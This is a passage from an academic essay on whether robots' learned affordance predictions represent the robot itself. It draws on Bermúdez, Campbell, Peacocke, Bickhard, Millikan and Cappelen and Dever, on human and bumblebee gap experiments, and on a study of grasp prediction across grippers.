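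and the dogs took it in 96% of trials, though they had never walked it. This is good evidence provided that they weren't following the smell of the meat.

The third is thinking about a place apart from what is there. Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for days without reward. Once these rats had found food at the end, they ran the maze almost perfectly. They must have learned the layout earlier and taken the place with food to be the same place that used to be empty.

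Bermúdez thinks a creature could build such a representation out of affordances. If a route leads from water to shelter, the reverse route leads from shelter to water. If another leads from shelter to food, the two together lead from water to food. A creature must also grasp that one place can offer different things at different times. A watering hole offers water at noon and danger at dusk, when predators come to drink, but its distance from the old tree stays the same. These principles connect the affordances a creature knows but don't give it shortcuts. He compares the result to the London Underground map, which shows how to get from any station to any other but doesn't let anyone work out a quicker way on foot. A dog with only this much would have walked the 64 m, because it also needs distances and directions to work out a shortcut.

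A robot that builds a scale map and plans routes on it would pass all three tests easily. Bermúdez treats such behaviour as evidence of an integrated representation because nothing simpler explains it, but engineers can inspect a robot's map directly. He connects maps to the self by arguing that a creature's awareness of itself as distinct from its surroundings can only be as rich as its awareness of those surroundings, and that the creature is one of the things in space. This makes a map a plausible requirement for self-awareness, but a map could be very detailed and still contain little information about whoever is using it.

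### Two claims in one book

Bermúdez makes these demands in the same book that argues that affordance perceptions have first-person content. The two positions are compatible if the claim about content concerns what certain states represent and the demands concern what it takes for a creature to be self-aware. He recognises that treating them as the same would make every perceiver of affordances self-conscious, which he says most theorists would find absurd. So he ranks three abilities, with feeling sensations lowest, behaviour that needs an intentional explanation next, and conscious recognition highest. First-person content can appear at the second level, but a point of view requires the third.

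His own wording is less consistent than this. One chapter ends by calling the information in ecological perception and the feeling of one's own body "the most primitive forms of self-consciousness". A later chapter says that these alone justify calling a creature self-conscious only in "a derivative sense". The later wording fits the 1995 paper better. Under the earlier wording, the creature in the continuous present would already be self-aware, and the thought experiment would have no point.

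### A thing with a history

Campbell also thinks that self-consciousness involves the past, but he requires a much more demanding reflective grasp of oneself, which includes grasping one's own causal structure. A physical object has causal structure in two respects. First, its present state depends partly on its earlier state. For example, the state of a car after a crash depends on how rigid its bodywork was. By contrast, the pool of light that a projector throws on a wall depends at each moment on the projector, not on the pool's earlier state. Second, a single object can be the common cause of many effects, because its properties work in combination. A bowl-shaped thing holds water if it is made of glass but not if it is made of wire mesh.

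People's minds have this kind of structure too. So does Baxter's network, because training left lasting effects on it, much as the crash did on the car. But Campbell requires the subject to understand that it has this structure.

Campbell and Bermúdez disagree about how much of a sense of time self-awareness requires. In Campbell's example, a hibernating animal may know that it is late spring without being able to tell one year's spring from another's. That is enough for what Bermúdez calls a point of view. Campbell argues that a sense of time that serves only action can never distinguish one year's spring from another's, because the season recurs but a particular past spring doesn't. He thinks a subject can think about particular times only if it has a narrative of what caused what, detached from what it is about to do. He says people have a use for such a narrative because, besides a fixed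 set of goals, they have a conception of how their lives have gone and how they want them to go on.

An invented robot suggests a more practical use. On Tuesday someone knocks its head camera, turning it by 2°. From then on the robot misses whatever it reaches for, by roughly

distance × tan 2°

which is 1.7 cm for a cup half a metre away and 2.8 cm for a switch at 0.8 m. A robot that learned only from its successes and failures would need many new attempts to correct its predictions. One that traced all the misses to a single event could correct its aim at things it hadn't yet tried to touch. It could also discard the positions it had recorded since Tuesday and keep the earlier ones.

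This robot would treat its records as products of its own encounters with the world, which is close to what Campbell asks for. It would also use a particular past time to decide what to do, though Campbell could say that it does so only through a detached narrative. Even so, the example shows how engineers could test his requirement without asking the robot about its life.

### Peacocke's three degrees

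In 1992, as Bermúdez recounts, Peacocke argued that a creature can recognise places again only if it has at least a primitive form of the first-person concept. On Bermúdez's view that concepts require language, this would rule out nonconceptual points of view altogether. Peacocke later allowed for a nonconceptual way of representing oneself, which he writes as a lower-case *i* in *The Mirror of the World* (2014). It refers to whoever is in the mental state, without describing them, and he thinks a squirrel, an octopus and a human being could all have it.

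He therefore distinguishes three degrees of self-representation. A subject at Degree 0 is conscious and represents its surroundings but not itself. At Degree 1 it represents itself without concepts, for example when it sees a tree as in front of it. At Degree 2 it has the concept "I" and can use it in reasoning and judgment.

He doesn't grade affordances as such, but his example of Degree 0 suggests he would put them at Degree 1. The example is a creature that drifts through a liquid, absorbs food from regions it passes through, and releases chemicals when it comes close to something with a dangerous shape. It makes no bodily movements, whereas seeing a cup as within reach guides a movement of the arm.

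Schellenberg (2016), in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content*, sees no reason to deny that Degree 0 creatures can perform bodily actions. She compares a map with a dot labelled "here" to one with a dot labelled "me", and argues that the first is enough. To see a glass as within reach, a perceiver needs some understanding of what reaching for it would involve and a point from which it both sees and would act, but it need not represent that point as the place where *it* is.

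Peacocke's own example supports Schellenberg. He says the creature releases chemicals because it is close to the dangerous object, and he doesn't think it has to represent itself to do so. If perceiving something as close can trigger the release of a chemical without an *i*, it is hard to see why perceiving something as within reach couldn't trigger an arm movement without one. In a reply to another critic, printed directly after Schellenberg's article, Peacocke maintains that the self can be part of how a scene is given to a perceiver even if it isn't among the things perceived. This shows that affordance perception could be at Degree 1, but not that it has to be. It seems to belong at Degree 0 unless something else in the creature's behaviour requires an *i*.

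Coordinating several body parts might require self-awareness. Simpson and Valente (2026), in *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, describe an argument by Shaun Gallagher that the body has no single zero-point, because perception and action relate to different parts of it along different axes. Baxter's camera was on its head and its gripper was at the end of its arm, so a cup might be 60 cm from one "here" and 20 cm from the other. A robot might connect these two locations by representing both as its own. More often, its software just converts one set of coordinates into the other, which doesn't require an *i*.

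Karen Neander discusses another job that Peacocke gives the *i*. On her reading, states that contain it go into a single file on the subject, so the subject no longer needs a separate representation of itself in each one. Neander doubts that the *i* exists, but the file still suggests a test. Information that enters it from one source should affect everything else that concerns the subject. If a robot sees that one of its gripper's fingers has snapped off, it should expect trouble with mugs, knobs and drawers before it has failed with any of them.

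Strictly speaking, a robot may have no place on this scale. According to *The Mirror of the World*, a subject is something capable of conscious states, so even Degree 0 requires consciousness. One can still ask which of the three structures a robot's representations have, while leaving open whether the robot experiences anything.

Another candidate is "objective self-awareness", the capacity for thoughts like "that's me". *Mirror self-recognition and self-identification* argues that recognising oneself in a mirror requires this capacity, and that awareness of one's body is not enough. Unlike Peacocke's *i*, a "that's me" thought can pick out the wrong individual.

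### What each addition would explain

If the extra capacities these authors require made no difference to what a creature does, a sceptic could fairly say that the disagreement was only about a word, with each author reserving "self-awareness" for whatever he finds impressive. The table shows the difference each capacity makes by comparing a robot that has it with one that has only a trained affordance model and acts on its predictions.

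| Addition | What a robot would have to do | What it would do with affordances alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what it has met before (Bermúdez) | Respond only to the second appearance of each picture in a new set | Respond alike both times |
| A map of its surroundings (Bermúdez) | Go straight between two places it has visited only from a third | Return through the third |
| Places apart from what they offer (Bermúdez) | Explore a building with no task, then go straight to a room when it first needs something there | Search for the room |
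| A shared representation of itself (Peacocke) | See that a finger is broken and lower its predictions for every task that uses it | Keep its old predictions until it retrains on failures |
| Its own causal structure (Campbell) | Trace many misses to one event and discard only the records made since | Relearn from new attempts and keep the bad records |
| "That's me" (objective self-awareness) | Pick itself out in an outside camera's picture and use what it sees to correct its movements | Treat the figure as part of the scene |

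Each addition would explain behaviour that affordances don't, so the dispute is about more than terminology. Bermúdez has another reason for his distinctions. He wants to explain how a child gets from perceiving affordances to saying "I", and that explanation needs intermediate stages that a child could reach.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for the first three rows. The robot succeeds there because it has a better representation of its surroundings and of its earlier encounters with them. It has to mark its position on the map, but a dot labelled "here" is enough. These capacities may be necessary for self-awareness, but a robot could have all of them without representing itself.

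The last three rows bear more directly on the self, though even these tests have easy solutions. Engineers could store the state of the gripper in an embodiment descriptor that every affordance model reads. When the camera detected a broken finger, the software would change one entry, which would lower all the predictions. The robot would then pass the test in the fourth row, yet the descriptor might be just a file that describes a gripper and that the engineers had connected to the right robot.

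A harder version of the test would give the robot descriptors of two identical arms, its own and its neighbour's, without labelling them. The robot would have to work out which descriptor to update, for example by detecting which arm moves when it sends a command. Roboticists have tested whether robots can tell self from other in this way. If the robot updated the right descriptor and then used it in tasks it had never practised, its behaviour would be much harder to explain without supposing that something in the robot stands for the robot itself.

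## The view that robot affordance predictions do not refer to the robot at all

Bermúdez and Prosser allow that a prediction such as "within reach" is about the robot, even if nothing in the robot represents the robot itself. Sceptics deny this on three grounds. Ecological psychologists, who continue Gibson's research, hold that perceiving an affordance involves no content. Other critics accept that an affordance map has content but attribute that content to the people who built the robot. Philosophers who doubt that action requires indexical thoughts hold that a prediction can guide an agent's action without being about that agent.

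### Perception without content

Favela and Chemero argue against representations using the example of earthworms, which Darwin studied. A worm plugs its burrow with leaves. On a standard account, it would have to represent a leaf, recall how large and pliable leaves are, and infer that this one would make a good plug. They find this implausible in an animal with no centralised brain. They think the worm perceives what the leaf affords, with no representation in between.

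Psychologists usually posit representations because a single image on the retina is ambiguous. A 10 cm arrow half a metre away and a 1 m arrow five metres away produce images of the same size, so the perceiver seems to need assumptions about how big arrows are. Favela and Chemero reply that perceivers move. If you shift your head sideways, an object straight ahead changes direction by

angle = arctan(head movement / distance)

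For a 10 cm shift, that is about 11° for the near arrow and 1° for the far one. The movement provides the missing information without any assumption about arrows.

On this account, the perceiver's body matters but is not represented. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, Turvey and his colleagues paired each affordance with an ability of the animal, so that "climbable" goes with "able to climb". The length of a robot's arm would then help determine what is reachable, even if no state of the robot represented the arm.

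Favela and Chemero also conclude that perceptions are neither true nor false. They explain mistakes by the conditions in which an animal perceives. In fog, the light doesn't carry enough information about a distant building, whereas a short-sighted animal fails to pick up information that the light does carry. A straight stick half under water looks bent to anyone with healthy eyes, but they can pull it out and see that it is straight. It doesn't look bent to a gannet, whose eyes compensate for refraction.

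Critics have accused ecological psychologists of bringing content back when they say that light "specifies" the surroundings. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja (2019), in *Ecological psychology is radical enough*, reply that specifying is a lawful correlation. A tree's rings correlate with its age in a similar way, but they don't describe it correctly or incorrectly. If perceiving an affordance consists only in responding to such correlations, it has no content that could be causally indexical.

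Most affordance models would not count as Gibsonian by this standard. Baxter's network judged still photographs, although ecological psychologists think vision depends on movement. In 2007, Chemero and Turvey criticised the formula of Şahin and colleagues for making affordances depend on representations. *Systematizing Gibsonian affordances in robotics* describes legged robots that come closer to what Gibson described, with controllers that respond to what they sense with little or no further processing. Engineers study how the properties of the robot and its surroundings interact, then design a controller that provably exploits that interaction. Such a robot may cross rough ground without classifying it as crossable. *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats affordances as properties of a robot and its environment together.

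All this may be true of worms and legged robots but not of affordance maps. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* objects to a similar generalisation from 1980s robots, arguing that explaining simple abilities without representations doesn't show that most of cognition can be explained that way. Affordance maps are an even clearer exception, because engineers deliberately build them to store information for later use. If a robot that computes such a map is doing something other than what Gibson described, his reasons for denying content don't apply to it. Oddly, the robot would then have content about what it can reach, even though the earthworm has none about leaves.

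A sceptic who wants to exclude the robot as well needs a separate argument that its map isn't a representation. *Representation and mental representation* (Rupert 2018) defends an account, partly inspired by the philosopher Fred Dretske, of what makes a computational structure a mental representation. The dispute is then about whether the map represents anything for the robot or only for its engineers.

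### Whose content is it?

A network trained on pictures in which people have outlined the graspable parts of objects learns to reproduce those people's judgments. The Baxter robot learned from its own attempts which grasps worked, but people still decided what counted as working, and they would have chosen a different criterion if they had wanted the robot to knock objects over.

In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard proposes a test for whether content belongs to the system itself. Something is a representation for a system only if it can be true or false for that system, which requires that the system be able to detect its own errors. A network that only sorts pictures into classes fails this test, because an observer has to say that one class means "graspable" and notice when a picture ends up in the wrong class.

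A robot can pass this test if it anticipates the results of its own actions. Before acting, it stores a pointer to a routine, such as closing the gripper, and a pointer to the internal state that should follow, such as a certain force-sensor reading. If it runs the routine and ends up in a different state, the anticipation was false, and the robot can detect this without an observer. Bickhard specifies an internal state because the account is meant to explain representation, so it cannot assume that the robot already represents the outcome in the world.

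Such anticipations also help an agent choose what to do. A frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk can choose between flicking its tongue and jumping into the water based on the outcomes it anticipates. Anticipations also make learning possible, because a system can learn from an error only if some part of it detects the error.

Applied to affordance models, the test gives different results for systems that compute similar things:

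| System | What determines success | Can the system detect its own errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on outlined pictures | People's judgments | No |
| GraspGen's discriminator | A simulated gripper | Only if a robot using it checks the results |
| Baxter while collecting grasps | Its force sensor, under a rule people wrote | Yes, when it compares a prediction with the sensor |
| Baxter's final network used without the sensor | The same rule | No |

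The network could be the same in the last two rows. By Bickhard's test, whether its predictions have content for the robot depends on what the rest of the robot does with the outcome.

A prediction can pass the test without being about the robot. Bickhard holds that a system that anticipates an outcome implicitly attributes to its environment whatever properties would produce that outcome. A robot that expects its gripper to hold a mug therefore represents something about the mug. The gripper helps determine whether the expectation is correct, but Bickhard doesn't say that the expectation is about the gripper.

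### Functions that a state can fail to perform

Millikan and Dretske describe another way content can belong to a system. A kidney has the function of filtering blood because earlier kidneys were selected for doing so. A diseased kidney still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan explains the content of representations by a similar history of selection, while Dretske appeals to learning. On Dretske's account, which Bickhard (2009) quotes in *The interactivist model*, learning gives an internal state control over behaviour because of what that state indicates about the conditions for success.

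Suppose a pattern inside Baxter's network tends to occur when an object is thick enough for the gripper to hold. Training strengthens the pattern's influence on the score because grasps succeed when it occurs. This gives the pattern the function of indicating that the object is thick enough. When it occurs in response to a pencil, which is too thin, it fails to perform this function, even if the robot never detects the error. The engineers chose the rule for success, but this doesn't make the content theirs. Natural selection helped determine what counts as success for infants, and we still attribute infants' perceptions to the infants.

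Bickhard objects that such functions make no difference to what a system does. In his example, a lion springs into existence, identical in every molecule to a lion in a zoo. Its heart pumps blood just as well, but has no function on these accounts because the lion has no evolutionary history. Robots raise a more practical version of the problem. If a factory copies one arm's trained network to a thousand others, none of the others has learned from failure. Millikan could reply that the copies inherit their functions from the original network, as our kidneys inherit theirs from our ancestors' kidneys. But if a random number generator happened to produce the same network, that network would control an arm equally well, and its states would still have no content on these accounts.

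This consequence is strange, but it is not an obvious refutation. A perfectly forged banknote may buy the same things as a real one, and only its history makes it a forgery. A state's history might likewise determine whether it is mistaken without changing what it causes.

Bickhard also argues that the correlation Dretske relies on can't have effects inside an organism, because only an outside observer can see both the internal state and the condition it indicates. This seems wrong for robots that learn by trial. When an object was too thin, Baxter's gripper missed it, and the miss changed the network. Thickness therefore affected the network, even though the network had no independent access to it.

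On Bickhard's own, stricter account, something serves a function when it helps a self-maintaining system persist. A candle flame is such a system because it keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in fresh air. A bacterium maintains itself more flexibly, swimming while it heads towards more sugar and tumbling when it heads away. Dropping a mug doesn't threaten a robot arm's existence, so on this account the grasp still seems to serve people's purposes. A robot that had to find its own charger would have more of a stake in whether its predictions were right.

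Even if Dretske's account gives the network's states content, it leaves open whether those states are about the robot. Baxter's gripper closes only to 37 mm, so a low score for a pencil could mean "thinner than 37 mm" or "too thin for this gripper". During training, both were true of the same objects. If someone fits a gripper that closes completely, the low score for the pencil is still correct on the first reading but wrong on the second. Training selected for successful grasps, which favours the second reading, but because the gripper never changed, it also selected for detecting whether objects were thinner than 37 mm.

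### Acting without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, describe François, who is about to be shot and ducks under a table. They think it is enough to explain his action that he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François. Their opponents hold that any such explanation is incomplete without an indexical thought, such as "I am about to be shot", so one possible agent who acts without such a thought would refute them.

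One of Cappelen and Dever's candidates is an imaginary robot called Robbie. Its map of the world has coordinates centred on the middle of the earth, and Robbie appears on it as just another object, labelled "R". When Robbie has to put a book on a table, its program finds the book nearest to R and activates movements that bring R to the book. Engineers then give Robbie goals as maps of how things should be, and it acts to make the world match them. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that this is action, although Robbie has no belief about which object on the map it is.

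Another candidate, Semiramis, resembles a trained affordance model. She is a demigod who can make a beer appear by intending it but can't do the same with a biscuit. She gets an electric shock whenever she intends a biscuit and a reward whenever she intends a beer. Eventually she intends only what she can bring about, without forming any belief about the limits of her powers. Success labels might likewise shape a robot's choices to fit its abilities without making it represent those abilities.

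Cappelen and Dever call it the "overrepresentation fallacy" to assume that an agent must represent whatever its success depends on. They give the example of catching a fly ball. If we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and the fielder stands where the ball will land, the angle α at which the fielder sees the ball satisfies

tan α = *gt* / 2*v*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *t* is the time since the ball left the bat and *v* is its horizontal speed. At 15 metres per second, tan α grows by about 0.33 every second. If it grows faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if its growth slows, the ball will land in front. A fielder can catch the ball by moving so that the growth stays steady, without any beliefs about tangents or rates of change.

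According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez replies that François could have all the listed beliefs and desires and still not duck if he believed he was someone else. Ofra Magidor points out that paralysis could also stop him, yet nobody concludes that a complete explanation of his ducking must include a belief that he isn't paralysed. Daniel Morgan finds Bermúdez's argument unpersuasive but thinks a parallel argument about time works better. If Prosser's regress succeeds, an agent must represent its relation to things but needs no word for "I".

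Robbie's label on the map, "R", also has a larger role in action than Cappelen and Dever suggest, even though it may look like any other label. Suppose a technician changes Robbie's program so that its goal is to bring S, a second robot, to the book. Robbie's motors would still move Robbie, and S would get no closer. The program works only if it uses the label for the robot whose motors it controls.

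### Millikan's alternative

Someone can accept that such a label is special and still deny that it is indexical. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* attributes this position to Millikan and calls it moderate, in contrast to Cappelen and Dever's radical one. ("De se" thoughts are thoughts about oneself as oneself.) Millikan (2001), in a revised version of her 1990 paper *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, proposes that if a person has an inner name for herself, it is special because it is connected to what she knows how to do. Robbie's "R" seems to be a name of this kind.

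Millikan denies that the inner name is indexical because of how people interpret indexicals. If you receive a postcard saying "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you need to find out who wrote it before you know who is leaving. But nobody has to check whose head a thought is in before using it. An inner name always refers to the same person for the thinker who has it, so Millikan thinks it works like a proper name.

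This argument is weaker for robots, because many robots can run the same program. Suppose a company installs a program containing the term "this arm" in a thousand robot arms. The term refers to a different arm in each copy, and each copy reads a serial number from its context to identify that arm. The term seems to meet Millikan's own definition of an indexical. But the example shows at most that a robot could have an indexical, since a network like Baxter's contains no such term.

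Millikan also suspects that perception and intention usually don't represent the self. She compares them to a honeybee's dance, which shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the hive, and no change to the dance would make it show the direction from somewhere else. Similarly, vision shows where things are relative to the perceiver, but no part of it stands for the perceiver.

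### What remains of causally indexical content

Millikan accepts that to act, we have to take account of our own causal powers. Her examples include the weight of things relative to our strength and distances relative to how far we can reach or jump. She denies only that the thoughts involved are indexical.

If Millikan is right, we should drop the word "indexical" but can keep both features it was meant to capture. Whether the prediction "within reach" is correct would still depend on the arm's powers, and the prediction would still bear directly on what the arm does. It could also be about the arm's relation to the cup, just as a bee's dance is correct only if the nectar lies in the right direction from the bee's hive, although nothing in the dance stands for the hive. Millikan's position is therefore close to Musholt's and Prosser's, and doesn't support the claim that the prediction has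 nothing to do with the robot.

On Cappelen and Dever's view, an affordance prediction may not refer to the robot at all. If an agent can act on a cup without representing its own relation to the cup, the prediction may represent only where the cup is. The arm's reach would help determine whether acting on the prediction succeeds, but not whether the prediction is true. This describes a possible robot, and we would need further evidence to show that any actual robot is like this. Cappelen and Dever suspect that much human action works this way, but they admit that this is an armchair suspicion.

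### Evidence that would count against each argument

Ecological psychologists would face a problem if an animal responded correctly to an affordance that nothing in its current surroundings specified and that its own movements couldn't reveal. A robot's behaviour is less likely to change their minds. If engineers edited a robot's stored map to mark a reachable cup as out of reach, the robot might stop reaching for it. This would be good evidence that the robot acts on a representation, but a follower of Gibson could reply that the robot therefore isn't perceiving affordances.

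The claim that all the content belongs to the designers is easier to test. Engineers could train a network on people's outlines, which mark pencils as graspable, and then train it on grasps attempted with Baxter's gripper. If the network's score for pencils fell without anyone changing the labels, its predictions would now depend on the gripper's failures instead of the annotators' opinions. To meet Bickhard's criterion, the robot would also have to detect a failed grasp and use the error, for example by trying a different grasp.

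Engineers could test whether a particular robot acts without first-person states by removing whatever identifies the body that its commands move, while leaving its map, goals and motors intact. If the robot could no longer fetch a book, its action had depended on more than impersonal information. Cappelen and Dever could still reply that the missing piece was an ordinary label rather than a first-person state. No experiment on an actual robot could refute their claim that some possible agent acts without such states.

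Evidence against Millikan would have to show that context determines what a robot's own states refer to. For instance, an affordance model might use the same internal term for "this arm" on every robot, and look up which arm it was controlling before predicting what that arm could reach.

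## Do a robot's predictions follow its own body?

To find out whether Baxter's low score for a pencil concerns the pencil's thickness alone or its fit with the gripper, someone would have to test the same pencil with a different gripper. More generally, researchers can test whether a robot's predictions follow its body by changing the body, keeping the scene fixed, and checking whether the predictions change to match what the robot can actually do.

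To put it more exactly, let *A*(*s*, *b*) be "yes" if body *b* can perform some action in scene *s*, and "no" if it can't. The most useful scenes are those in which two bodies get different answers:

*A*(*s*, *b*₁) ≠ *A*(*s*, *b*₂)

A prediction that follows the body has to change with the body in these scenes and stay the same in all others. Without the second requirement, a robot that expected less success in every scene after any change of gripper would get some of the changes right by accident.

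Experimenters can either alter one individual's body or compare individuals whose bodies differ, as Warren did with short and tall stair climbers. Altering a body is harder to arrange but more informative, because it also shows how long the individual takes to adjust and what it needs in order to do so.

### People on blocks

In 1987 Leonard Mark had people wear 10 cm blocks on their feet and judge the highest chair they could sit on. The blocks raised the true limit because they in effect lengthened the wearer's legs. *Sensitivity to changes in dynamic affordances for walking* (Walter, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first judgments were too low and reflected what people could do without the blocks. The judgments gradually improved over a series of trials, although Mark gave no feedback and didn't let anyone practise sitting. Mark and his co-workers later found that small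 exploratory movements, such as the sway of a standing body, were necessary and sufficient for the improvement.

These people's first judgments failed the test, just as Baxter's final network would fail it with a new gripper. They still seem to have been judgments about what the people could do on the blocks, though mistaken ones. The best evidence for this is that the judgments then moved towards the new limit without anyone correcting them. A network whose training has ended has no comparable way to improve.

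Walter and colleagues changed people's abilities instead of their size. They taped out a path 8.9 m long and 30 cm wide and asked 14 people how far they could walk along it without stepping on the lines. Each person made eight judgments with no added weight, eight with a 9.1 kg vest, and eight with 4.55 kg on each ankle. Beforehand, the participants took ten steps on the spot, blindfolded, to feel how the weights affected their movement. They walked the path only after judging it.

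People judged that they couldn't walk as far with the weights, and they were right. Their estimates rose by about 15 cm from one judgment to the next with the vest and by about 12 cm with the ankle weights, becoming more accurate in both cases. Without weights there was no reliable trend. Common sense doesn't explain this improvement, though it may explain some of the initial drop, since everyone knows that carrying weight makes balancing harder. Working crew on a ship at sea, who had to allow for the motion of the deck as well as for ankle weights, showed the same pattern.

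### Raising the floor

The opposite experiment keeps the body the same and changes what the eyes receive. *Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes one that Warren and Suzanne Whang ran with gaps in a wall. Large and small adults first judged which gaps they could walk through without turning their shoulders. Both groups judged that a gap had to be at least 1.16 times their own shoulder width.

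A person looking at a gap doesn't see the width of her own shoulders, so Warren and Whang looked for something in the view that could stand in for it. For someone standing on the same flat floor as the gap,

*G* / *E* = 2 tan β / tan α

where *G* is the width of the gap, *E* is the height of her eyes, β is half the angle that the gap takes up in her view, and α is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap. Both angles are available to the eye, and together they give the gap's width in eye heights. Shoulders are about a quarter as wide as the eyes are high, so 1.16 shoulder widths come to about 0.29 eye heights.

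Warren and Whang then raised the floor behind a screen without telling anyone. This made α smaller, so the same gap appeared wider in eye heights. A woman whose eyes are 160 cm above the real floor should accept gaps wider than 0.29 × 160, or about 46 cm. If a false floor reduces her effective eye height to 140 cm (an invented figure), she should accept gaps wider than 0.29 × 140, or about 41 cm. People's judgments shifted this way, and the boundary stayed at almost the same fraction of the effective eye height.

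The judgments changed although nobody's shoulders had. So when someone tampers with the signal people rely on, they fail the other half of the test, which requires a prediction to stay the same when the possibilities do. Their judgments normally follow their bodies because eye height and shoulder width are correlated and experience has calibrated one to the other. Warren notes that a person wearing a backpack may have to recalibrate, because it widens her without raising her eyes. A prediction can therefore follow the body without the perceiver measuring the part of the body that matters, which is roughly what Musholt and Prosser would expect.

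### Bumblebees at a gap

Bumblebee workers from a single colony vary widely in size. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, used this variation to compare bees with wingspans from 18 to 33 mm. They trained the bees to fly through a tunnel between their hive and a foraging area, then blocked the tunnel with a thin wall that had a gap of one of seven widths, from 20 to 60 mm. They filmed 400 flights from above and removed the wall after each one so that the bees wouldn't get used to it.

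A bumblebee's body is about half as long as its wingspan, so a bee can get through a narrow gap by flying sideways. In experiments by Ravi and colleagues, bees of every size turned fully sideways at gaps narrower than 30 mm, and only the larger ones tended to turn at 60 mm. Between those widths, larger bees turned more than smaller ones. When the researchers divided the width of the gap by each bee's wingspan, the flights of large and small bees fell along a single curve.

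Before crossing, the bees also flew from side to side in front of the gap. The time they spent on this fitted the formula

seconds = 2.344 × (gap / wingspan)^−1.842

For a 40 mm gap, a bee with a 20 mm wingspan has a gap-to-wingspan ratio of 2 and should spend about 0.65 seconds inspecting the scene. A bee with a 32 mm wingspan has a ratio of 1.25 and should spend about 1.6 seconds inspecting the same scene, more than twice as long.

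A flying bee can't use eye height, because its height above the ground varies. Warren explains how the side-to-side flights could provide a scale instead. A hovering bee moves sideways by rolling its body, and for small angles its sideways acceleration is the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the roll angle in radians. A bee that starts from rest and holds a roll of 0.1 radians (about 6°) for a tenth of a second reaches

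9.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.098 metres per second

If an edge straight ahead now sweeps across its view at 1 radian per second, the edge is about 0.098 m away. Trigonometry gives the width of the gap from the direction and distance of both edges.

This calculation gives the width in metres, but a bee doesn't need metres. If experience has calibrated its sideways speed in wingspans per second, the calculation gives the width in wingspans. For a bee with a 25 mm wingspan, 0.098 metres per second is 3.9 wingspans per second, and a 50 mm gap is 2 wingspans wide. The wingspan affects the result through the calibration, much as the arm's reach of 0.85 m affected the earlier network through its two learned numbers.

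The experiment compared different bees but did not alter any of them, so each bee's calibration might be as fixed as a trained network's. Locusts are better evidence that insects can recalibrate. According to Warren, they do so at each stage of growth by walking across gaps with their new bodies. Bees may learn from contact with the edges, which their wings hit in about 40% of flights through gaps as wide as their wingspan.

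Ravi and colleagues caution that their result doesn't necessarily mean that bees model themselves internally or are aware of their own size. By Bermúdez's test, the result might even be evidence against bees having content, if a fixed law relates how far a bee turns to the ratio of gap to wingspan. Following the body is therefore not enough for having content about the body.

### Two grippers on one arm

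In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) changed a robot's body while keeping the objects the same. They started from outlines drawn by people in the UMD dataset and kept the labels for two actions, grasping (as with a handle) and wrap-grasping (closing the hand around the body of something like a mug or a can).

The researchers then checked the labels with a simulated robot. It was a UR5e, an arm with six joints, fitted with one of two parallel-jaw grippers, which open to 85 mm and 140 mm. They put each object in 200 positions on a table. For each point that people had marked, the arm tried to grasp the object from five directions. The point kept its human label if at least one attempt lifted the object stably. Otherwise, the researchers relabelled it as background, the same label they gave to everything people had left unmarked.

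From these labels they trained a network that takes an object's shape, as 2,048 points in space, and an embodiment descriptor of 21 numbers:

| How many numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 4 | How far out the arm reaches, how close in it can work, and the lowest and highest positions of the gripper |
| 5 | The widest and narrowest opening of the jaws, the length of the fingers, the width of their pads, and the sideways offset of the palm |
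| 12 | The lower and upper limits of the six joints |

The network analyses the shape in three stages. At each stage it computes features, which are numbers that respond to patterns in the shape such as a thin edge or a curved side. A small additional network turns the descriptor into a multiplier γ and an offset β for each feature, and then

new feature = γ × old feature + β

Suppose a feature has the value 2.0 on broad, curved surfaces and makes the network more likely to predict a wrap-grasp. For the wide gripper, γ might be 1 and β might be 0, so the feature would stay at 2.0. For the narrow gripper, γ might be 0.2 and β might be −1, so the feature would become −0.6 and the same surface would make the network less likely to predict a wrap-grasp. The real network adjusts 320 features at the first stage, 640 at the second and 1,024 at the third.

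Yaseen and colleagues scored the network by overlap, which is the number of points in both the network's answer and the correct answer for an action, divided by the number in either. If ten points are correct and the network marks ten, eight of them correctly, the overlap is 8/12, or 67%. The network scored 1.18 percentage points higher with the descriptor than without it, averaged over the two actions. For wrap-grasps, the overlap rose from 64.32% to 65.12%.

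This is a small gain. The researchers take it to confirm that predictions must account for the robot's body, but they report only one result for each version of the network, so chance in training may explain some of the difference.

### Two cans and a pitcher

The sizes of the objects suggest another reason why the gain was small. A gripper can close around a round object only if its jaws open wider than the object:

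| Object | Width | 85 mm gripper | 140 mm gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | 68 mm | Yes, with 17 mm to spare | Yes, with 72 mm to spare |
| Large can | 102 mm | No, 17 mm too wide | Yes, with 38 mm to spare |
| Pitcher | 145 mm | No, 60 mm too wide | No, 5 mm too wide |

The correct answer changes with the gripper only for the large can, so a network that ignored the gripper could be right in five of these six cases. Yaseen and colleagues list 13 objects by size, and the gripper changes the answer for only three of them, the large can and two mugs. A network that ignored the gripper could therefore be right in 23 of the 26 combinations of object and gripper. An average over all objects mostly measures how well the network recognises shapes, so even a perfect descriptor might raise it only a little.

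A more direct test would give the network the large can twice, changing only the number for the widest jaw opening, and check whether the predicted wrap-grasp disappears. The soup can and the pitcher would serve as controls, because the predictions for them shouldn't change. The researchers used the objects' sizes to work out which grasps are possible, but they don't report how often the network's own predictions change when they should.

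Even a perfect score on the large can would not show that the network had learned how a gripper's opening relates to the width of an object. The arm was the same throughout, and the researchers report that the two configurations differed only in how far the jaws opened, 85 mm or 140 mm. The network could have used these two values only as labels for the grippers. A test with a third gripper, absent from the training data, could show whether it had learned the relation. If that gripper opened to 110 mm, the network should predict that it can grasp the 102 mm can but not a jar 120 mm wide.

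### Grasps that never succeed

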